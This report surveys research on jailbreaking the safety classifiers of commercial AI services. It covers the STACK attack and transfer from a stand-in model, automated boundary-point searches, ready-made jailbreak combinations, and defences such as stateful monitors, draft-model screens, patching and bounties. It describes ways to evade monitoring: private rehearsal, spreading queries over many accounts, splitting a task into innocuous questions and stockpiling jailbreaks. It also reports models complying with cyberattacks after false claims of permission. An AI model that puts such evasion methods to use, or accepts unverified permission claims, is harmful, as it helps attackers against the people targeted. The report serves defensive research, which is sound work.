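Most published transfer rates come from tests on ordinary refusal training, so they provide little information about the classifiers that providers put around their models. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute have run three tests that are more relevant to these classifiers. One attacked an open-source copy of a layered defence, one attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's real classifiers, and one sent the same ready-made jailbreaks to four closed services. The tests differ most in how much the attacker had to send to the target.

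| Target | What the attacker sent to it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source defence, attacked directly | At least 800,000 queries, judging by the search settings | 71% of questions answered |
| The same defence, with the attack prepared on a stand-in | Up to 40 queries per question, after some testing to choose the best candidate | 33% of questions answered |
| Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 queries | A universal jailbreak |
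| OpenAI's input classifier | 800,000 queries | A universal jailbreak |
| Four closed services | About 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques | Hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two services, none on the other two |

### A layered defence built from open parts

In *STACK*, a study first released in June 2025, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a defended system entirely from open-weight models. One classifier reads the prompt, a small chat model (Qwen3-14B) writes an answer, and another classifier reads the answer before the user sees it. The best classifiers were copies of Gemma 2, a small general-purpose model from Google, prompted with written instructions and a few worked examples. They did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had trained from the same model to detect harmful content.

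The researchers set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most services. Their main test set, ClearHarm, contains very harmful requests with no plausible innocent use, and only answers with the highest harm score counted as successes. An existing attack that rewords each request in 40 ways got no answers. The researchers' own attack, STACK, finds a separate jailbreak for each layer and joins them in one prompt. It got answers to 71% of the requests.

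To do this, the attack needed feedback showing which layer had blocked each failed attempt, and it failed very often. The study doesn't give a total number of queries, but its settings imply at least 800,000 if every search ran to the end. A commercial provider could have logged all of them.

The researchers then built a stand-in pipeline, with classifiers based on a Qwen3 model and a much simpler set of instructions. They developed the classifier jailbreaks there and used them on the original pipeline. The success rate fell to 33%. Preparing this version of the attack took 15 hours of computing on a high-end graphics chip, compared with 507 for the direct attack. McKenzie and colleagues say monitoring would be less likely to catch it, because it requires "only the 40 queries" in which the attack rewords the request.

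### What the 40 queries leave out

The researchers counted a question as answered if any of its 40 rewordings worked, so someone with 30 questions could send up to 1,200 queries. About 20 of those questions would still count as unanswered, and they alone would account for 800 failures. Some of these failures might not raise a flag, because the researchers also counted moderately harmful answers as failures.

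A success rate of 33% within 40 tries can also mean a very low rate per try. If every try had the same chance of working, that chance would be about 1%. With the hypothetical 2% risk of detection per failure used earlier, the attacker would succeed before being detected only about a third of the time. But some questions are probably much easier than others, and an attacker who gave up early on the hard ones would do better.

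The study's abstract describes the 33% as initial evidence that attackers can design such attacks with no access to the target. However, to save time, the researchers chose among their prepared jailbreaks by trying them on the target's individual components, which a customer of a commercial service usually can't do. An outsider would have to test complete prompts on the live service. With ten candidates for each classifier, for example, there would be 100 pairs, and trying each pair 40 times on one question would take 4,000 queries. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this is a multi-armed bandit problem, like finding the best-paying slot machine without wasting too many coins. Good methods for such problems would need fewer queries. A realistic total is probably in the hundreds or low thousands, far more than 40 but far less than 800,000.

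Only the classifier jailbreaks had to transfer. To jailbreak the chat model itself, the researchers used the rewording attack, which already worked well on Qwen3-14B without classifiers. A closed model with strong refusal training would probably refuse many prompts that Qwen3-14B answered.

The most serious limitation is that the classifier in this pipeline read the answer only once it was complete. Services that show an answer while the model is still writing need a classifier that judges the text as it grows, and that classifier sees the harmful content before the part of the answer meant to fool it. The researchers couldn't get a version of their jailbreak adapted to such classifiers to transfer, and they conclude that their transfer attack would be ineffective against them. OpenAI's activation classifiers on GPT-6 Astra, which can pause an answer midway, are closer to this harder case.

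The classifiers were also weaker in some ways than commercial ones. The researchers say in their summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), that unlike Anthropic, they didn't generate large amounts of training data for their classifiers, and that their models were probably much smaller than commercial ones. The 33% is therefore good evidence that classifier jailbreaks can transfer, but a poor estimate of how often they would transfer to a real service.

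### Keeping classifiers private and different

Providers can make the direct attack much harder by not revealing which layer blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues advise making all refusals look alike and sending every request through all the layers, so that attackers can't identify the layer from response times. When they wrote the final version of the study, Claude Opus 4 revealed which component had blocked a query, and attackers could infer this for GPT-5. The researchers found weaknesses in both systems by attacking their components separately. FAR.AI then worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to reduce the risks, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025).

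Uniform refusals don't help against someone who has prepared the attack elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that providers tightly control access to their classifiers. Providers shouldn't release the classifiers or closely related models, either as open-weight models or as separate moderation services that customers can query. They should also make their classifiers meaningfully different from any model an attacker might practice on, for instance by training them on private data or starting from an unpublished model.

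Several companies have published models of the kind this advice is about, including Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard. OpenAI offers a moderation filter as an online service, which is less useful for private testing because OpenAI receives the queries. Google's case is the most relevant because it also runs the closed Gemini models. If Gemini's filters were closely related to ShieldGemma, attackers could practise against a very similar model on their own machines, but McKenzie and colleagues don't say what filters Gemini uses.

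Withholding safeguard models hurts developers who can't build their own and depend on published ones. A provider can avoid most of this harm by publishing one classifier and deploying another, as long as the two are different enough.

It is unclear how different the stand-in and the target must be to keep an attack from transferring. In the STACK experiment, the two used models from different companies with very different instructions, and the attack still succeeded on a third of the questions. The most effective jailbreaks in Chang and colleagues' study also transferred well between unrelated models, but those models had all learned to refuse from the same examples. Private training data may therefore protect a classifier better than an unpublished starting model does, although neither study tested this.

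### A search on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers

An attacker who has no good stand-in for a classifier can search for a jailbreak on the live service. In November 2025, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues did this to the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). Their automated search gradually improves a jailbreak using only whether the classifier flagged each query.

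The search produced a universal jailbreak for each system. Anthropic knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded in this setting, and OpenAI knew of none that had worked against GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written jailbreak. The researchers then asked new biological questions and scored the answers by the specific technical details they contained.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
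| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with it | 25.5%, or 68% with basic follow-up prompting | 75.6% |
| Best score within 50 tries, averaged over the questions | 39.9%, or 80.4% with follow-up prompting | 94.3% |

The average scores exclude attempts that the classifier blocked or the model refused. The finished jailbreaks therefore still failed some of the time, and they would have kept adding flags to an ordinary account.

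The classifiers were harder to get past than the models' own refusals. For the refusals, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that a person had found, and *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, UK AISI's summary of the work, describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop. The results in earlier sections on transfer between models without strong classifiers are mostly about getting past refusals.

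Each search cost less than many monthly software bills, so money wouldn't have stopped an attacker. Flags would have been a much bigger problem. Davies and colleagues used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they say that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban. As an invented example, if a classifier flagged half of 660,000 queries and the provider closed each account after 100 flags, the search would use up 3,300 accounts.

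How much that matters depends on the price of an account. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave argued that bans are currently a weak defence because resellers make new accounts cheap. Gleave proposed a minimum deposit, which wouldn't require customers to prove who they are. If an attacker lost $5 with each closed account, 3,300 accounts would cost $16,500, or 50 times as much as the queries.

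UK AISI thinks providers will find it very difficult to stop this kind of attack just by improving the classifier. A stricter classifier might make the search longer, but every decision to block or allow a query still gives the attacker information. The institute recommends batch-level monitoring instead, because the search leaves a conspicuous pattern across hundreds of thousands of queries. Even a provider that closed accounts slowly would have plenty of time to notice this pattern.

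The experiment is only indirect evidence for this recommendation. It shows that the classifiers weren't enough on their own, but because the accounts were exempt from bans, it couldn't show whether monitoring would have stopped the search in time. An attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts, and the provider would then have to link those accounts.

Testing jailbreaks privately would remove the evidence that batch-level monitoring relies on. An attacker with a copy of Anthropic's classifier could run all 660,000 queries on their own hardware and send only the finished jailbreak to the monitored service. This is the strongest reason to follow McKenzie and colleagues' advice to keep classifiers private.

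Attackers who have only a rough stand-in would probably do much worse. Davies and colleagues know of no transfer attack that has produced a universal jailbreak to get the biological questions that either company's classifier should block past it. But most of the earlier jailbreak methods they discuss weren't aimed at classifiers, so this may be partly because few people have tried.

The search also took a lot of skill. Davies and colleagues spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. They withheld some details to make copying harder. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, so the result doesn't show that the classifiers fail at their intended purpose.

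Anthropic and OpenAI have both reproduced the attack and developed measures against it. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, classifiers that read the model's internal activations seemed more resistant than those that read text. Randomly switching between two similarly trained classifiers also seemed to help, even though the attack could beat either one alone. Both measures might also make it harder to rehearse attacks on a stand-in. A classifier that reads activations depends on those of the closed model, which a stand-in doesn't reproduce. But Gleave warns that such classifiers can make a system's layers of defence fail together, since several of them then depend on the same activations.

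### Ready-made jailbreaks on four closed services

Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) tested how much an attacker can achieve with prompts that never change in response to the target. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote most of them because providers patch prompts that circulate widely. Each test prompt combined several techniques, such as a role for the model to play and a false claim of authority. Software chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester designed another 500.

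The team sent these combinations to the services in June and July 2026. It screened each one on a few requests and gave the successful ones harder tests. A combination counted as universal if it got harmful answers to at least 75% of 72 requests in one of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
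| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert designed the 500 combinations without tailoring them to any model or field. Even so, 77% of them were universal in at least one field on Grok 4.5, and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone trying them in random order would need one or two attempts on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, and about two for Gemini. With random combinations instead of the expert's, it would take about 16 attempts for Grok and 56 for Gemini. An attacker who cared about one particular field would need more.

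Attackers leave few traces of failed attempts on these two services because they hardly need to search for a jailbreak. They don't need a stand-in model either, since knowing which public techniques tend to work is enough. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching online.

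No combination on the same list worked on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. With zero successes among 500 combinations, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, so a larger list of similar quality might contain a few that work. But an attacker would have to send hundreds of failing combinations to find one, and the estimated costs cover only model usage fees, not lost accounts.

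The security company F5 (2026) also placed Fable 5 at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom when it added the new models to its own ranking in August. F5 used different tests from FAR.AI, so the gap between the two models probably isn't due to FAR.AI's choice of techniques.

### Why the services differ so much

The gap seems to depend largely on how much work a company has put into each field. When FAR.AI tested the earlier Grok 4.3, ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biological weapons. None were universal for them on Grok 4.5, but it did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four fields. Gleave says that developers generally began with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that new safeguards take roughly a year to get ready. Anthropic and OpenAI have been deploying layered defences since mid-2025.

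Some fields are also easier to protect. A provider can block biology questions very broadly, though this annoys some customers. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the service treated this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. Providers can't be as strict about programming, because malicious code can look much like ordinary system software and coding tools bring in a lot of revenue.

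This makes the leaderboard's 75% threshold a particular problem in testing for cyberattacks. A combination that worked on three of the first eight cyber requests would have dropped out at the first screening, even though one good answer can be enough for a cyberattacker. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't rule out narrow jailbreaks.

In a check of 600 answers, the automatic graders missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that people judged successful, but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. The true numbers for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably higher than those in the table. But Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. They think this matters less than it used to, citing recent work by Anthropic researchers in which jailbreaks hardly reduced the abilities of newer models.

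FAR.AI describes the test as a minimum standard. The results are somewhat dated because they predate GPT-6 Astra and the later versions of Fable. The team left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to do better on the most robust services, where fixed prompts tend to reach a limit. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, while FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a new open-weight model.

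Attackers can't easily do those weeks of work on a private machine. According to Gleave, jailbreaks developed with full access to an open-weight model transfer less well than they did a few years ago, because companies train their models in increasingly different ways. The strongest method combines persuasion techniques, which get most of the way to a working jailbreak, with an automated search that makes it reliable. Attackers can develop much of the persuasion privately, but without a good copy of the classifier, they have to run the automated search on the live service.

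Private rehearsal is therefore probably most useful against services with moderately strong safeguards, which block many prompts but not a well-chosen one. An attacker hardly needs it against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro outside biology. Prepared prompts would have to be considerably better than FAR.AI's to work against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or the attacker would have to adapt them on the service itself, where the provider can see the attempts.

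## Defences that do not need failed attempts

If a rehearsed jailbreak works on its first live query, the provider has no refusals to count. It has to recognise the jailbreak from the prompt, from the answer, or from what the same person asks next.

### Watching for misuse that succeeds

Batch-level monitoring, which UK AISI recommends as a defence against long automated searches, can also cover queries that the model answered. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a test for monitors of this kind. A stateful defence keeps a record of earlier queries.

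The researchers needed new questions because the public ones were either too easy or not harmful enough. Two Claude models answered over 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a public collection on hazardous knowledge, without refusing. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models mostly got it wrong. About 1% passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, plus 15 on cybersecurity. Some of the agreed answers may be wrong, since the researchers relied on agreement between models instead of having experts check them.

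The benchmark measures how much a closed model helps an attacker who already has a weak model without safeguards:

uplift = share answered correctly with the closed model's help − share the weak model answers correctly alone

The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did little better than guessing. In one of the four jailbreaks tested, a small case of private rehearsal, the researchers prepared 12 suffixes for each biology question on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, and sent them to closed models. The other three jailbreaks also had 12 calls per question.

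| Target | Correct when asked directly | With suffixes prepared on Llama 3 8B | With the best of the other three jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 27.3% | 46.7% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 32.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 18.7% |

GPT-5 scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options because refusals counted as wrong answers. The prepared suffixes worked as well as any other method against Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did not work against GPT-5.

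Uplift also depends on what the attacker already has. A much larger open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help, so the uplift was zero. The comparison is slightly biased against GPT-5, because a Qwen3 model was one of the three used to select the questions.

Brown and colleagues measured detectability by testing how well detectors could separate prompts based on the refused questions from prompts based on WMDP. Llama Guard 3, a public safeguard classifier, reached an AUROC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts, and 0.89 after training on examples of the same attacks. Attackers who split a task into innocuous-looking questions often got past all the detectors, including the stateful ones.

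The stateful detector keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, regardless of their age or whether the service refused them, and a language model reads them together. On the spread-out tasks, this raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard.

Those scores understate the problem of false alarms. With the detector set to catch 90% of attackers, only 13% to 19% of the users it flagged were attackers, or four to seven innocent users for each attacker. Attackers are much rarer on a real service, so the ratio there would be worse. A provider could use a detector like this to choose accounts for a closer look, but not to ban people automatically.

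Keeping a record for each user also helps less if the attacker has several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a monitor that works across accounts. An ordinary monitor scores how suspicious each request is, and the system groups similar requests from all users. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones side by side. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

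The researchers hid cyberattacks in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attack campaigns, compared with 75% for an ordinary monitor with a similar rate of false alarms. With a hundred for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor caught 55% of campaigns.

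Six testers then made over 100,000 attacks on the monitor in two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see its scores and groupings. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same jailbreak after switching accounts.

Rehearsal would remove some of this evidence, since the discarded variants would never reach the provider. But someone who uses a universal jailbreak for dozens of questions sends similar text each time, and the monitor could group those uses. The experiment can't show how well that would work, because the testers developed their jailbreaks on the monitored system. A monitor like this should still be hard to practise against privately, because its decisions depend on other customers' traffic, which attackers can't download.

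In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that if a provider can't link an attacker's accounts and the attacker can keep retrying, no monitor that rarely blocks harmless requests can reliably stop a task made up of individually acceptable requests. The proof doesn't cover jailbreaks that produce a recognisably harmful answer, which a classifier can catch without linking any accounts. In the paper's experiments, an attacker who learned from blocked attempts succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one with a fixed plan. Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need something beyond better monitoring, such as reliable links between accounts or a cost for opening new ones.

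*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, most of them written with a language model's help. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95 on harmful tasks split into steps. This is encouraging for providers facing rehearsed prompts, because an attacker can disguise the purpose of a prompt but still needs the agent to carry out the harmful action. However, even an accurate monitor may raise the alarm too late.

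But every set-up did poorly when Pramod and colleagues counted a flag only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends out the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 71 would count as a success on the usual measure, even though the agent had already sent the data.

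### Testing prompts on small models

A rehearsed jailbreak that succeeds has worked on at least two models, the stand-in and the target. It may therefore work on a third, which the provider can use as an alarm. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, propose running each incoming prompt on a very small "draft" model before the real model sees it. The draft model writes 20 answers, which the user never sees, and a classifier checks each one. The service blocks the prompt if

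unsafe drafts / all drafts > 0.15,

so four unsafe drafts out of 20 are enough. The draft model doesn't have to fall for the jailbreak every time. In the researchers' tests, harmless prompts almost never produced an unsafe draft, while jailbreaks often produced at least a few.

The draft models had 125 million and 135 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the models they protected. Cai and colleagues compared the better of the two screens with ordinary uses of the same classifier, Llama Guard 2.

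| | Compared with reading only the prompt | Compared with reading the prompt and the real answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reduction in missed jailbreaks | 32.4% | 17.38% |
| Accuracy on harmless prompts | 98% for both | 98% for the screen, 98% to 99% for the alternative |
| Time to reject a jailbreak | 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, up from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, down from as much as 334 |

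Results varied widely around the averages. Misses fell by 57% for the suffix method from 2023, but by only 7.74% for AutoDAN, which writes more natural text. Recent jailbreaks are mostly fluent, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to how the screen would perform against them. The difference between using the screen and reading the real answer varied so much that the screen must have done worse in some tests.

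The slower method waited for the complete answer, so the time saving would be smaller against a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop much sooner. The harmless prompts were everyday requests for writing, reasoning and general knowledge, and 2% of them still triggered a block. A biologist or security engineer would probably be blocked more often. The tests also used 50 harmful requests and three older open-weight models as targets, so they are weak evidence of how the defence would perform on a service such as Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra.

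A provider wants a draft model that is easy to jailbreak, whereas an attacker does best with a stand-in that is hard to jailbreak. The draft model should react to anything that would jailbreak the real model. The newer small models that Cai and colleagues examined reacted less to jailbreaks, so improving a draft model's safety training could make it worse at detecting jailbreaks.

Attackers could also test prompts privately against this whole screen, because the draft models, the classifier and the researchers' code are all public. They could then send only the prompts that pass. If the screen caught 70% of otherwise working prompts, an attacker would need to prepare about 3.3 times as many to get the same number through, but the extra failures would happen on the attacker's own machine.

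Cai and colleagues argue that such attacks are difficult because an automated search would have to fool the large model without triggering the small one, and the two models break text into different units. They didn't test this. The difference in units makes one kind of search harder, but it doesn't stop someone from writing prompts in ordinary language and checking each one against both models. A very small model may also misunderstand a complicated prompt that a large one follows easily, in which case its drafts would look harmless.

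A provider could make rehearsal harder by training its own draft model and keeping it private, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend for classifiers. The attacker would then need a stand-in for the screen as well as for the target model. Nobody has measured how often a prompt that passes a public screen would also pass a private one.

### Patching needs an example

Once a provider has seen a jailbreak, it can train its classifiers to block that jailbreak and others like it. Anthropic tested this in 2025 on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system. It split the prompts into halves by date, had language models write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on those variations. The share of later prompts that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

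Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though putting it into service could take days. It wrongly flagged 21.5% of GPQA-bio, a set of difficult but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9% before. Anthropic thinks that training on more harmless biology questions could reverse most of this increase. If it can't, each round of patching might make the service a little less useful to biologists.

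The test is good evidence that retraining stops people from reusing known tricks. It is weaker evidence about new tricks, because both halves came from the same red-teaming effort and probably contained many of the same ideas. An attacker who has practised in private is more likely to have a trick that the earlier half didn't contain, and needs only one prompt that still works, as 42 did in the test.

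The classifier also needs training examples. While a jailbreak exists only on its inventor's computer, the provider has no example of it to vary and train on. The provider can get one in three ways: the attacker uses the jailbreak and the provider notices, somebody else discovers it independently, or somebody who has it reports it.

If the provider first sees a jailbreak when someone uses it, the patch comes after at least some of the harm. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, while an attack that exposes a more basic weakness could take weeks or months to fix. Ten days is short compared with a weapons project that takes months, but it is plenty of time to steal data.

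Bounties let a company buy jailbreaks before anyone uses them. Anthropic's 2025 programme paid at least $1,500, and more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Finders who only want money might sell, but those who want to misuse the model won't. Anthropic acknowledged that the programme could fail if universal jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere, and said it could raise its payments. If the bounty fell below that outside value, the private and black-market jailbreaks that Anthropic considers unlikely in its safety argument would become more likely.

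Anthropic also planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the bounty hunters' traffic to test how well the classifiers identify people who get past the defences. This could show whether monitoring works without failed attempts, but only if Anthropic scores the successful queries separately. Bounty hunters fail often, so a monitor that detected only failures would do well in the test but miss an attacker who had practised privately and made no failed attempts on the service.

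Testers have since had more trouble finding jailbreaks to report. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), over 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer defences had produced no universal jailbreak by January 2026, although testers still found narrower ones. This is good news about the defences, but it leaves Anthropic with fewer examples of universal jailbreaks, the most serious kind, to learn from. The automated search by Davies and colleagues shows that a new method can find what many hours of ordinary testing miss.

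### An attacker who waits

The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some attackers may be saving their best jailbreaks for more capable models. If so, providers who judge their safeguards by the attacks they see will overestimate how strong those safeguards are.

The essay supports this with a simple model. An attacker can use a jailbreak once, either now or after D months. The chance that it still works halves every h months, because the provider may improve its classifiers, someone else may report the jailbreak, or it may fail on newer models. Meanwhile, the value of a working jailbreak grows by its original amount every T months, which is how long AI capabilities take to double. The expected value of waiting, compared with 1 for immediate use, is

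2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/T).

After D months, the value of a working jailbreak is growing at a relative rate of 1/(T + D) per month, and its chance of working is shrinking at a rate of (ln 2)/h. The attacker should wait until the two are equal, which gives a best delay of

h/ln 2 − T,

or zero if this is negative. For T, the essay uses 4.3 months, the doubling time that the evaluation group METR found for the length of tasks AI models can complete. The table applies the formula to several half-lives.

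| Half-life of the jailbreak (h) | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value compared with immediate use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.35 |

With a half-life of six months, an attacker who waits the ideal time gains only 22% on average and has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. Many attackers would probably take the certain result now. Below a half-life of about three months, no wait improves the average result. The case for stockpiling therefore depends on jailbreaks lasting a year or more. Unknown software flaws do last that long, with a median of about five years by an estimate the essay cites, but providers can retrain a classifier much faster than users worldwide can update their software.

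The little evidence on how long jailbreaks last doesn't fit a constant half-life. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, counted how many jailbreaks already known to the bounty programme 0DIN worked on successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because testing was cut short when Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026. If these counts are a fair guide, about 70% of the jailbreaks survived the first change of model, and only about 12% of those survived the second.

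That is a serious problem for an attacker who waits for a new model, because the new model is also the most likely reason for the jailbreak to stop working. If the jailbreak has a 12% chance of surviving, the new model would have to be worth over eight times as much to the attacker as the old one to justify waiting. A jailbreak that nobody has reported might be more likely to survive than those in 0DIN's collection, since the provider has never trained against it.

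How long a jailbreak keeps working also depends on the provider. Davies found only a weak relationship between a model's scores on capability tests and its resistance to jailbreaks (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and attributes improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. A jailbreak might therefore last a long time at a company that neglects its safeguards, but an attacker would have little reason to save one there because new ones would be easy to find.

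The growth in value is just as uncertain. According to the essay, it could level off or accelerate. If the value doubled every 4.3 months instead of growing by a fixed amount, then with a half-life of six months the expected value would rise forever, and the attacker would never use the jailbreak.

The opposite result follows if open-weight models keep pace. A jailbreak is worth only what it adds to the help an attacker can get freely at home. If open-weight models stay L months behind, that advantage after D months is

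(1 + D/T) − (1 + (D − L)/T) = L/T.

The advantage no longer depends on D, so it never grows, and the attacker does best to use the jailbreak immediately. With the three-month gap mentioned earlier, the advantage stays at about 0.7 in the essay's units. Waiting makes sense only if the gap widens or if the newest models can do something especially valuable that older ones can't.

The model also assumes that the attacker has to choose between using the jailbreak now and using it later. Someone who could use it today without losing it would have no reason to wait. The risk of losing it after a single use depends on the provider's monitoring. If the provider notices most successful misuse and patches the jailbreaks involved within days, a careful attacker will save theirs for something important. Better monitoring could therefore reduce everyday misuse while encouraging a few patient attackers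 to stockpile jailbreaks, so a month with little detected misuse doesn't prove that nobody has a working one.

Despite its title, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* doesn't document anyone holding jailbreaks back. Its author thinks it "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling them, by analogy with the stockpiling of software flaws. Such a group would have trouble knowing how useful its stockpile was, since it could find out whether an old jailbreak still works on the newest closed model only by querying that model.

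## Hacking groups caught using Claude and open-weight models

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had used Claude and DeepSeek models in attacks between May and August. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the groups could have developed jailbreaks on one of them and then used those jailbreaks on Claude. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which follows an article in WIRED, gives no sign that they did this, and the groups mostly told the models that they had permission.

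### Four groups with open servers

All four groups had left their servers open to anyone on the web, so CrowdStrike could see how they worked and which models they used. Most of the models were versions of Claude.

A group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 organisations in an attack on Argentine health care. CrowdStrike found evidence that the group stole login details and medical records from at least one of them. The group used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with one AI agent directing the steps of an attack and another carrying them out.

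A Chinese-speaking group broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia and also went after companies in Brazil and the United States. It mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, along with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat. Claude scouted the target, a person chose what to do next, and Claude then attacked on its own.

The other two groups were less skilled, and both ran their models with simple, publicly available software. The Russian-speaking group seems to have wanted money. The Indonesian-speaking group compromised several Indonesian government domains, one in Bangladesh and some private targets. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that, according to CrowdStrike, these two groups still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concludes that such campaigns are limited more by how much AI use a group can pay for than by its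 engineering skill.

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told WIRED that the groups used no new exploits. They attacked common, preventable weaknesses, but faster and in greater numbers than people could alone. In almost all cases they used older models, perhaps partly to save money. Older models aren't always weak, though; Claude Fable 5 hands the requests that its classifiers block to one of them, Opus 4.8.

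### Persuading the closed model

All four groups got past the models' safeguards, often by presenting an attack as authorised security testing. The more skilled groups built a careful story, while the others sometimes tried to bully the model into accepting one. Attackers had used the same approach in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms.

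Cisco Talos, a threat-research group, found much the same in a larger collection of evidence. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex log prompts on the user's computer, and Talos collected logs that attackers had accidentally exposed. It found no sophisticated jailbreaks in them. Usually the attacker said something like "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied.

One person was emailing tens of millions of old addresses. The model at first objected that the plan was close to phishing, but dropped the objection when the sender claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the sender's own website. That claim was inconsistent with the datasets. In another case, a Portuguese-speaking tester got a model to run a password attack with about 1.9 million guesses, none of which worked. The same model had refused to run a different exploit on a live website without written authorisation.

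Lies about permission work because security professionals ask for the same help. A provider that refused every request to probe a server would lose those customers, and it can rarely check who owns the server. Whether a model refuses also depends heavily on how someone asks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused offensive hacking tasks so consistently that the nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish its test. Yet the Chinese-speaking group got the newer Opus 4.8 to attack government networks.

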